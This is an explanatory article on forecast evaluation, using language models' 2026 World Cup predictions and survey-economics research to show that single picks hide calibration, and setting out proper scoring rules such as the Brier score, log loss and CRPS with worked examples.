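# Why asking language models for point predictions hides their calibration

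## Point forecasts, probability forecasts and calibration

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions in ordinary language. People now ask them to forecast elections, prices, sports results and much else. A model can reply with a single answer, such as the name of the winner, or with a probability for each possible outcome. Only the probabilities show how sure the model is, so only they let anyone check later whether it was as sure as it should have been. Statisticians call this property calibration.

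Several research groups collected language models' forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup (48 teams, 104 matches) before the results were known, which makes it a convenient source of examples. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models which team would win the tournament. Each reply had to contain one final pick and a probability for every team, with the probabilities summing to 1. Each model answered under four conditions (with and without web search, and with either the pick or the probabilities first), which produced 28 replies. Eighteen picked France and five picked Spain, the eventual winner.

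Suppose that one of the replies naming France gave France 18%, Spain 16%, Argentina 12%, and Brazil and England 9% each, and spread the other 36% over the remaining 43 teams. These figures are invented. Recording only the pick would show a wrong answer and omit that the model had France barely ahead of Spain and thought it 82% likely that France would not win. Now suppose a second model gave France 60% and Spain 4%. Its pick would also be France, so the picks alone would not distinguish the two models, although the first gave Spain, the eventual champion, four times the probability that the second did. Casual use mostly produces picks without probabilities. When Paul (2026), in *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?*, put one prompt to four chatbots, all four named Spain and only Microsoft's Copilot attached a figure, of 16–17%.

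### The two forms of forecast

A point forecast is a single answer with no probability attached, such as a named winner, a yes or no, a scoreline, or one number. A probability forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome or, for a quantity, a distribution over its values. A point forecast of the number of goals in a match might be "two", while a probability forecast might give 8% to no goals, 20% to one, 26% to two, 22% to three and 24% to four or more.

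For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected probability forecasts from four chatbots with web search for all 104 matches. Each forecast gave the probabilities of a win by the first team, a draw and a win by the second team, based on the score after 90 minutes. Before Brazil met Norway in the round of 16, one chatbot gave 55%, 25% and 20%. Norway won 2–1. The point forecast "Brazil" can only be marked wrong. The probability forecast included a 45% chance that Brazil would not win, and one match cannot show whether 45% was too low. An evaluator would need to check how often the favourite won across many matches in which the chatbot gave it about 55%.

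Anyone who has the probabilities of a Brazil win, a draw and a Norway win can work out the pick by choosing the largest, but the pick alone isn't enough to recover the probabilities. "Brazil" is the right pick whether Brazil has a 40% chance of winning (with 30% each for the draw and Norway) or a 95% chance.

Unlike picks, probabilities also have to sum to the right total. Exactly four teams reach the semifinals, so a forecaster's 48 probabilities of getting there must sum to four. Several of the replies that Schröder and colleagues collected broke this rule, including some whose four picks were sensible.

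Elicitation is how someone obtains a forecast, including the wording of the question and the form of answer it requires. Given the same probabilities of 55% for a Brazil win, 25% for a draw and 20% for a Brazil loss, the answer to "Who will win?" is "Brazil", the answer to "Will it be a draw?" is "no", and the answer to "How likely is a draw?" is 25%.

Asking for the most likely score instead of the most likely result can change which result a forecaster appears to pick. A forecaster may reasonably think that 1–1 is the most likely score, at 12% say, and also that a home win is more likely than a draw, because the chance of a home win is the sum of the chances of 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and every other winning score. Schröder and colleagues asked for both the most likely score and the three result probabilities in every match forecast. With web search on, the score matched the most probable result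 in 83.8% of forecasts when the instructions put the score first, and in 79.7% when they put the probabilities first. An evaluator who kept only the scores would therefore record a different result from one who kept only the most probable results in roughly one forecast out of five or six, even though both used the same replies.

### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

Accuracy is the share of questions where the outcome a forecaster picked, or rated most likely, occurred. *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) compared ten chatbots that each forecast the whole tournament in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 46 of the 72 group-stage results right, an accuracy of 63.9%.

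An accuracy figure means little without the number of options and something to compare it with. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), a separate test that scored models on their picks, reports 63.9% accuracy for match results, which is about twice the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three options. It reports 32.7% for the half-time and full-time results taken together, which is about three times the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine options. The models did better relative to guessing on the combined results, even though their accuracy was lower. On match results, they did slightly worse than the rule of always backing the side that the bookmakers' handicap favoured, which was right 64.4% of the time.

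Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events a forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 events and 35 of them happen, its 70% forecasts are calibrated. They are overconfident if only 25 happen and underconfident if 45 happen.

Resolution is the degree to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that turn out differently. If nine in ten favourites in one group win and half of those in another group win, a forecaster that gives 90% to each favourite in the first group and 50% to each in the second has separated the safe matches from the doubtful ones, while a forecaster that gives 70% to all of them has not.

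An invented set of 100 matches shows how accuracy, calibration and resolution differ. In 50 of the matches, one team is much stronger, and the favourite wins 40 times (80%). The other 50 are closer, and the favourite wins 30 times (60%). Three forecasters back the favourite in every match but give different probabilities that it will win.

| Probability given to the favourite | Accuracy | Average gap between stated and observed rate | Resolution |
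|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every match | 70% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% in uneven matches, 60% in close ones | 70% | 0 points | 0.01 |
| 99% in uneven matches, 90% in close ones | 70% | 24.5 points | 0.01 |

Resolution is calculated by grouping the matches by forecast probability, squaring the difference between each group's observed win rate and the overall rate of 70%, and averaging the squares over all the matches. For the forecaster that says 80% or 60%, the difference is 0.1 in both groups, so the resolution is 0.01. The forecaster that always says 70% has a resolution of zero, because all its matches fall in one group, whose win rate is the overall rate.

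The forecaster that always says 70% is repeating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. It is perfectly calibrated but useless to someone who wants to know which matches are risky. The forecaster that says 99% or 90% sorts the matches just as well as the one that says 80% or 60%, but it is poorly calibrated. A reader who took its numbers literally would expect an upset in one of every hundred uneven matches and would see one in five. The picks don't reveal these differences, because all three forecasters made the same 100 picks and got the same 70 right.

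Real data contain both faults, or similar ones. Schröder and colleagues found that 27.9% of World Cup matches were level after 90 minutes. Someone who gave every match a 27.9% chance of a draw would have been exactly calibrated on draws, but would have given evenly matched teams the same chance of a draw as mismatched ones. Nobody could have known that figure beforehand, though the draw rate at earlier tournaments would have served the same purpose. The average draw probability across the seven models was 24.7%, which is further from the observed rate than the constant forecast would have been. This is not evidence that the models forecast worse, because they varied their probabilities from match to match, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.2 points in a sample of 104 matches.

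The same researchers asked for a confidence score alongside the probabilities, a single number from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence in its forecast as a whole. This score is the clearest case of ranking without calibration. The researchers ranked the scores separately for each model and condition, because models use the scale differently. The most likely result occurred 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1% of the time in the highest. The score therefore distinguishes easier matches from harder ones well, but the researchers do not interpret it as a probability of being right.

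Shianifar and Faiud's figures suggest why that caution is sensible. They collected one confidence value with each predicted group-stage score. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest average confidence, 73.3%, and got 59.7% of results and 6.9% of exact scores right. It was overconfident by about 14 points if its confidence referred to the result, and by about 66 points if it referred to the exact score. Across the ten chatbots, average confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). This is consistent with the finding that confidence ranks matches well within a model, because each model can order its own matches sensibly while two models use "70%" for quite different degrees of certainty. A single confidence value also omits the rest of the distribution. A model that is 60% confident of a home win may have given most of the other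 40% to the draw or to an away win. For this reason, Shianifar and Faiud do not present their figures as a full calibration analysis.

### Ways to obtain a model's uncertainty

With a human forecaster there is little choice except to ask. A language model is a program that its users can run repeatedly and, if they have access to its workings, open up. There are four main ways to get uncertainty out of one:

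- The user can ask for a stated probability, which the model writes out as part of its reply, as in "Spain, 17%".
- A developer can read the probabilities of the output tokens, the words or word fragments from which the model builds its text, and see for example that "France" had 0.6 and "Spain" 0.3 at the point where the name was due.
- An experimenter can run the same question many times with some randomness in the output and count how often each answer comes back.
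- A researcher with access to the network can train a small additional model to estimate, from the internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes the question), how likely the answer is to be right.

These methods can give different numbers, and they do not all measure the same thing. The count over repeated runs is the easiest to misread. A model that gives France an 18% chance of winning and every other team a lower chance could name France in every run, because France is the correct answer when the prompt asks for the most likely winner. Likewise, the 18 picks of France among the 28 replies do not mean that France has a 64% chance of winning.

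### The claim in two parts

The first part of the claim is that point forecasts lack the information needed to judge calibration. This is a matter of logic, as the three forecasters with identical picks illustrate. The second part is that the missing information matters in practice, because leading models often make the same picks, so comparing their picks measures very little.

Ding and colleagues provide the best support for the second part. Their four chatbots rated the same result most likely in 92% of the 104 matches, and their accuracy ran from 65.4% to 68.3%, a difference of three matches. Calibration varied more. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency after sorting the forecasts into bins, ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. Gemini had the smallest calibration error but also the lowest accuracy. ChatGPT and Grok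 agreed on the most likely result in every match, so scoring their picks could not tell them apart. Their calibration errors, however, were 0.111 and 0.097. A gap that small over 104 matches may well be luck.

Agreement between models is also poor evidence that they are right. *WorldCup Arena* found that its models agreed with one another far more often than they were correct. In Schröder and colleagues' data, all 28 replies named Portugal as the winner of Group K, but Colombia won it. Only probabilities could show whether a model gave Colombia nearly the same chance as Portugal or almost no chance.

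Point forecasts do not always hide differences between models. Models agree on single matches, where there is usually a favourite, but less reliably on a champion out of 48 teams. The ten chatbots that Shianifar and Faiud tested chose Brazil four times, France three times, Argentina twice and Spain once, and the six in a press round-up by Fabunmi (2026), in *World Cup 2026*, were split among three teams. More detailed point forecasts can also reveal differences without any probabilities. *WorldCupArena* (2026), a different project from *WorldCup Arena*, lists three systems that each predicted 68.0% of results correctly but ranged from 10.3% to 13.6% on exact scores.

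A more serious difficulty is that models that pick the same outcomes may also give similar probabilities. Schröder and colleagues found that the match probabilities of their seven models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. They also compared the models in pairs on a score that uses all three probabilities, and none of the 21 pairs differed by more than chance could explain. Full probabilities make it possible to measure a difference in calibration, but one World Cup may not have enough matches to detect a small one.

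## What a point forecast leaves out

If forecasts contain only picks and no probabilities, an evaluator can't measure their calibration, no matter how many matches they cover.

### Why picks do not identify probabilities

If a forecaster answers a yes/no question with whichever answer it thinks more likely, a "yes" shows only that it puts the probability of the event between 50% and 100%. With several possible outcomes, its pick shows only which one it thinks most likely. The probability it gives that outcome can still be small, such as just over a third for a match with three possible results or just over 2% for a tournament with 48 teams.

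Many different sets of probabilities therefore lead to the same picks. For example, if a forecaster moves each of its probabilities halfway to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, 70% becomes 85% and 20% becomes 10%. No probability crosses 50%, so the picks stay the same, and so does any statistic calculated from the picks and the outcomes. Yet the old and new probabilities cannot both be calibrated, because events that happen 70% of the time do not happen 85% of the time. An evaluator who has only the picks cannot tell which set of probabilities produced them, however many questions there are.

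Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten yes/no questions, and seven of the events happen. One gives every event a 70% probability and the other gives every event 95%. Both answer "yes" every time, so both are 70% accurate. But the first forecaster expected seven events to happen, while the second expected nine or ten. If 95% had been the right probability and the events were independent, there would have been only about a 1% chance that three or more of them would fail to happen. Ten questions are therefore enough to give fairly strong evidence that the second forecaster is overconfident, but only if the forecasters report their probabilities as well as their yes/no answers.

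Scoring by accuracy rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting which side it favours. If it thinks an event is 70% likely, it expects to be right 70% of the time by answering "yes" and 30% of the time by answering "no". But suppose it also has to state a probability, and the evaluator still scores only accuracy, counting anything above 50% as a "yes". Then 51%, 70%, 95% and 100% all have the same expected score, so the forecaster has no incentive to report 70% rather than exaggerate. Under other scoring rules, such as the Brier score, the honest figure has the best expected score.

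The proof favors picks by assuming that every forecaster switches from "no" to "yes" at exactly 50%. Juster (1966), in *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, studied surveys that asked American households whether they planned to buy a car or another expensive item. He interpreted a "yes" as a sign that the household's probability had passed some cutoff, which depends on the wording and probably varies between households. He gave the example of a family holiday that he had not planned but would very probably take. He would probably have answered "yes" if asked whether he "expected" to take it, "don't know" if asked whether he "intended" to, and "no" if asked whether he "planned" to. Asked for the chances, he would have given a phrase like "very good" or a number like nine out of ten.

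### One number for an uncertain quantity

A point forecast of a quantity is harder to interpret than a pick, because there are several reasonable ways to reduce a distribution to one number. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The median has half the probability on each side, and the mode is the most likely value. The three coincide when the distribution is symmetric with one peak, but many quantities, including most delays, are skewed.

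Suppose that a forecaster gives a product a 40% chance of launching in 3 months, and a 20% chance each of launching in 5, 9 and 20 months. The mode is 3 months, the median is 5 and the mean is 8. All three are honest answers to "How many months until the launch?", and each is the best answer under a different score:

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being exactly right |
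|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (mode) | 65.8 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 5 months (median) | 49.8 | 4.6 | 20% |
| 8 months (mean) | 40.8 | 5.2 | 0% |

Squared error penalizes a 12-month miss 144 times as heavily as a one-month miss, so the small chance of a very late launch moves the best answer later, to the mean. Under absolute error, moving the answer one month later adds a month of error for every earlier launch date and removes a month for every later one. The best answer is therefore the median, where an earlier launch and a later one are equally likely.

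Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, worked out which summary of a distribution, such as the mean or median, each score rewards, and used a simulation to show how misleading it can be to score a forecast on the wrong one. The simulation compared three forecasters over 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error (the error divided by the forecast). The statistician lost on absolute error because it reported the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median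 had an absolute error of 0.86, lower than all three.

The problem is common. In three of the four surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents judged forecasts by absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome. This score favours forecasts that are much too low. In the launch example, it would favour the answer of 3 months.

The mode is awkward to score. Counting exact hits rewards it when there are only a few possible outcomes, as with launch dates in whole months or the results of a match. When a quantity can take any value, exact hits almost never happen, so an evaluator has to accept answers within some margin. Gneiting notes that the best answer is then the middle of the interval of that width most likely to contain the outcome, which need not be the mode. Gneiting left open whether some other score could reward exactly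 the mode. Heinrich answered that question in 2014 in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, which *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) cites. As Heinrich's title indicates, no score rewards exactly the mode in general.

Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking for a named summary, such as the mean, and using a score that rewards it. A request for a "best guess" does neither, so forecasters can choose which summary to report. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines what economists do with this freedom, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects both single numbers and distributions for economic growth and inflation. Most of the single numbers were close to the centre of the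 same person's distribution. Those that differed tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the person's own mean, median or mode, a tilt that nobody could have detected from the single numbers alone.

Confusing one summary of a forecast with another, such as the mode with the median, can also make the forecast appear to have changed more than it did. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, set its main events in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team considered this one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence was 2031 at the time, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When the team released new estimates, several newspapers compared the old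 mode with new figures based on medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030. Starting the comparison from 2027 adds about a year to that shift.

Language models also tend to give one number unless someone asks for more. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, compared its method with a baseline model that read all the evidence in one prompt and answered in one pass. The baseline would normally have given only one number for a continuous quantity, so the researchers also asked it for an uncertainty range. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), however, found in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that a model's internal activations carry information about the mean, median and spread of the numbers it would produce.

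### How picks can suggest a bias that is not there

An outcome that is never the most likely one never gets picked, however often it happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a home win 45%, a draw 28% and an away win 27% in each of 100 matches, and these probabilities are exactly right. It picks 100 home wins and no draws, but about 28 matches end in draws. A forecaster that gave every draw 2% would also pick none, so the number of draws picked cannot distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a badly biased one. The sum of the draw probabilities can distinguish them, because it is 28 for the first forecaster and 2 for the second. The models in *WorldCup Arena* predicted between 8 and 14 draws where 27 occurred. *WorldCup Arena* interprets this as conservatism, but it would also be consistent with calibrated probabilities.

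Demographers ran into the same problem decades ago. In a 1970 survey of American women, 40.5% said they intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more in the next five years. The demographers Charles Westoff and Norman Ryder called this "overshooting" and suggested that the women had failed to foresee how bad the times would be for having children. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, showed that the gap could arise even if the women had judged their chances correctly. If every respondent has a 51% chance of doing something and knows it, all of them will answer "yes" because it is the better of the two answers allowed, but only about half will do it.

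The error can run in the other direction too. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, reported that households classed as not intending to buy accounted for most actual purchases. This can happen even when no one misjudges their own plans. In an invented example of 1,000 households, 50 have a 60% chance of buying a car and say "yes", and 950 have an 8% chance and say "no". On average, 30 of the households that said "yes" buy a car, as do 76 of those that said "no". The survey appears to have found 50 buyers and missed most of the real ones. If the chance among the 950 then rose to 10%, another 19 would buy on average, but no answers would change. Juster thought that such surveys had forecast poorly partly because they don't detect changes in probability below the cutoff for saying "yes".

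### The case for point forecasts

People usually ask for a forecast because they have to choose one action, and sometimes a single pick is all they need. For example, if an office competition pays only for naming the champion and sharing the prize is not a concern, the best entry is the most likely team, whether its chance is 18% or 60%.

A yes/no answer is also enough when the decision has a fixed threshold and the question is whether the probability exceeds it. Suppose a shop can pay $1,000 to protect itself fully against a flood that would otherwise cost it $10,000. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 10%, so the shop needs only the answer to "Is the chance above 10%?" and not the exact figure. If the shop asked "Will there be a flood?" instead, a forecaster that puts the chance at 30% would say "no", and the shop would save $1,000 while accepting an expected loss of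 $3,000.

The same holds for quantities. If each month of delay past the planned date costs a company three times as much as each month the launch comes early, the best planning date is the one by which the launch has a 75% chance of having happened. In the example above, that is 9 months, which is not the mode, median or mean. A forecaster who knows these costs can give the company that date, which is all it needs for this decision.

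In these cases, the forecaster must know the threshold or the costs before answering, and they must not change afterwards. A second shop whose protection costs $6,000 has a threshold of 60% and would have to ask again, whereas one stated probability would serve both shops. Most people who ask a chatbot what will happen do not mention a threshold, and may not have worked one out. Even when a pick is exactly right for the decision, nobody can later use it to check the forecaster's calibration.

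Manski's analysis shows that even a large number of point predictions allows only a limited test of calibration. If forecasters are calibrated and answer "yes" when they think an event is more than 50% likely, then in the long run at least half of the events to which they say "yes" must happen, and at most half of those to which they say "no". Manski tested this on a survey that asked young Americans in 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, and of those who did not, 42% were, so both groups passed. The group who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses clearly failed, since only about 16% were. The births survey showed a milder failure, with only 41% of the women who intended to have their next child within two years doing so.

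A large set of picks can therefore expose gross overconfidence, provided that no single unforeseen event affected many of the answers. It cannot expose a forecaster that gives 95% when it should give 70%, because both figures lie between 50% and 100%. The test is even weaker with three possible results, because a calibrated forecaster's picks then only have to be right a third of the time. The models in *WorldCup Arena* had an average accuracy of 63.9%. That would fit a calibrated forecaster that gave its picks about 64% on average, but the picks do not show whether these models would have given 50% or 90%.

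An evaluator can learn more by varying the question instead of adding events. Asking a model whether the chance is above 50%, then 75%, then 60% narrows its estimate to a small range, although this is just a slow way of collecting a probability.

A simpler remedy is to attach one confidence figure to each pick. For a yes/no question this is enough, because "yes, 70%" also gives the probability of "no". It works less well with three or more outcomes, because one figure doesn't show how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. An evaluator could check whether teams given 60% win about 60% of the time, but not how well the forecaster judges draws.

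Verbal answers are a poor substitute for a probability. In one US government survey, women could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether they expected to have more children. Manski points out that these answers are hard to interpret if respondents differ in what they count as "uncertain". Survey researchers mostly preferred such questions because they thought people could not give sensible probabilities, but Manski was unsure whether there was any evidence for this view. According to Juster, almost all the Census Bureau interviewers who had used both kinds of survey reported that people found the probability questions easier.

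For a quantity such as the time until a launch, "5 months, 70% confident" has no clear meaning, because the launch will almost never come at exactly 5 months and the forecaster has not said how close counts. A range with a probability, such as "between 3 and 9 months, 80%", is clear, and an evaluator can test many such forecasts by counting how often the outcome falls inside the range. The range still does not show how the other 20% is distributed, so an outcome outside it could be a launch in month 10 or in month 20.

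## How scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Every score below is a loss, so lower is better. A rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in their review of the theory, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, that accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster that believes 70% has the same expected accuracy if it says 95%.

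### The proof for the Brier score and log loss

For a yes/no question, let q be the stated probability of "yes". The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the answer is yes and q² if it is no. Log loss is −ln q if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − q) if it is no.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The honest report therefore has the lowest expected score, and any other report raises that score by the square of its difference from p.

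The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The honest report, q = p, is therefore again the only one that minimizes the expected loss.

The algebra is the same if p is the true frequency of the event instead of the forecaster's belief, so probabilities that match the true frequencies have the best average score in the long run, even if the forecaster has no incentive to score well. This matters for language models because a chatbot usually has no information about how anyone will score its answer.

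Consider again the ten events of which seven happened. Forecasters that gave every event 70%, 95% or 100% would all have the same accuracy, but their other scores differ:

| Probability given to all ten events | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite |

The 95% forecaster did worse on both scores than one that gave 50% every time. Log loss is infinite in the last row because that forecaster gave a 100% chance to three events that did not happen.

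Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster that believes 70% expects a distance of 0.42 if it says 70% and only 0.30 if it says 100%, so exaggerating improves its expected score. Gneiting and Raftery showed how much a similar score can distort forecasts, using 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, with a width equal to the spread of the runs multiplied by some factor. The runs were too close together, because the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their spread. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the curves. The linear score, which is the height of the curve at the observed value, was best at a factor of 0.05, which would have shrunk each forecast almost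 to a point.

With three or more outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences for all of them. Before Brazil played Norway, one chatbot gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won, so the score was 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80², or 1.005. Giving each result a third would have scored 0.667. Log loss uses only the probability of what happened, so it was −ln 0.20, or 1.61, and would have been the same however the chatbot had divided the other 80%.

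The several-outcome Brier score runs from 0 to 2, whereas the usual yes/no version runs from 0 to 1. A 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) averages the squared differences over the possible answers instead of adding them, which would turn the 1.005 for Brazil against Norway into 0.335. Anyone comparing Brier scores from two sources needs to check which version each one used.

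### Scores for quantities

For a quantity such as the number of months until a launch, a forecaster can state quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the 50% quantile is the median. Quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores one quantile at a time. For level α, forecast x and outcome y, it is

α(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − α)(x − y) if y is below x.

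At the 90% level (α = 0.9), the loss is 0.9 for each month the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each month it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly therefore adds 1 − α per month to the loss if the outcome turns out lower and reduces it by α per month if the outcome turns out higher. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the chance of a lower outcome is exactly α, so reporting the honest quantile minimizes the expected loss.

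The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. It treats the forecast as an answer to every question of the form "Will the launch happen within z months?" and adds up the Brier scores over all values of z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the quantity is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS equals twice the average quantile loss over all levels, so it is easy to compute from a list of quantiles. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

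Suppose two forecasters each give five quantiles for a launch date, and the launch comes in month 10. They have the same median, but the second forecaster is much more confident.

| Level | Wide forecast (months) | Loss | Narrow forecast (months) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.10 | 4.5 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.50 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 8 | 1.40 | 5.5 | 3.15 |
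| 90% | 16 | 0.60 | 6 | 3.60 |
| Average | | 1.48 | | 2.30 |

Doubling the averages gives a CRPS of 2.96 months for the wide forecast and 4.60 months for the narrow one. These figures are exact if each forecaster puts a 20% chance on each of its five values, and approximate if the five values summarise a smoother distribution. Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, so a point forecast of 5 months would score 5. If the launch had come in month 5, the wide forecast would have scored 1.16, the narrow one 0.20 and the point forecast 0. Confident forecasts score better when they are right, and only an average over many launches can show whether the confidence was justified.

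When the outcomes are a few ordered categories, the same construction gives the ranked probability score. A forecaster that expected a home win is penalized less for a draw than for an away win, whereas log loss doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes.

Forecasts given as ranges need to be judged on their width as well as on how often they contain the outcome. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty for any miss, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. A launch forecast of "between 3 and 9 months" therefore scores 6 if the launch comes in month 7 and 16 if it comes in month 10. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a volatile series and compared three methods of producing 95% ranges, with 100,000 forecasts from each. All three methods captured about 95% of the outcomes. One method had the narrowest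 ranges on average because it shrank the range to a point when the series was most volatile. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for ranges from the true distribution, which were slightly wider.

### Why proper rules can disagree

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true probabilities have the best expected score. Strict propriety does not determine which of two wrong forecasts is better. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, because any strictly convex function of the probabilities generates one.

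Suppose that 10 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gave every event 1%, and another gave every event 20%.

| Probability given to every event | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.362 |

The correct forecast of 10% scores best on both measures. Of the two wrong forecasts, 1% has the better Brier score and 20% has the better log loss.

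The shop that could pay $1,000 to prevent $10,000 of flood damage should do so if the chance of a flood exceeds 10%, but other shops have different thresholds. A shop that relies on the 1% forecast will wrongly go without protection if its threshold is between 1% and 10%. A shop that relies on the 20% forecast will wrongly pay for protection if its threshold is between 10% and 20%. Which forecast is worse therefore depends on how many shops have thresholds in each range.

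Schervish (1989) generalized this connection in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, with a method that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. Under mild conditions, a proper score for yes/no forecasts is a weighted total of the losses that users with different thresholds would suffer. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%. It therefore puts much more weight on the mistakes of users who worry about small risks, the same users whom the 1% forecast misleads.

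An evaluator can avoid choosing the weights by plotting the average loss at every threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this plot a Murphy diagram and extend it to forecasts of means and quantiles. In the example, with loss measured as a share of the damage at stake, the average loss at a threshold of 5% is 0.095 for the 1% forecaster and 0.045 for the 20% forecaster. At 15%, the losses are 0.085 and 0.135. The curves cross at 10% and coincide below 1% and above 20%. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, some proper rules favour one forecaster and some favour the other.

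Ehm and colleagues also show that all proper rules must agree in expectation when two forecasters both make ideal use of their information and one has everything the other has and more. The better-informed forecaster then gets the better expected score. Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) lists three causes of disagreement between rules: forecasters who each know something the other does not, models that describe the process incorrectly, and limited data. All three are likely when an evaluator compares language models.

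It is less clear how often the choice of scoring rule changes a conclusion. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers write that researchers often find the choice matters little, but usually after trying only a few popular rules. When Merkle and Steyvers applied a wider family of rules to forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied greatly. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose which forecaster wins, so naming the rule in advance is safer.

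### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the calibration term, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and averages the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed rate, weighting the groups by size. Resolution is calculated the same way, but with the gap between each group's observed rate and the overall rate. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus itself, which is the score of a forecaster that always states the overall rate.

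In the example of 100 matches, favourites won 80% of the uneven games and 60% of the close ones. They won 70% overall, so the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

| Stated in uneven / close matches | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| 80% / 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.200 |
| 85% / 55% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.2025 |
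| 99% / 90% | 0.063 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.263 |

For the last forecaster, the gaps are 0.19 in the uneven matches and 0.30 in the close ones, and the average of their squares is 0.063. The forecaster that said 85% or 55% was slightly miscalibrated, but it scored better than the perfectly calibrated one that always said 70%, because it distinguished between the two kinds of match.

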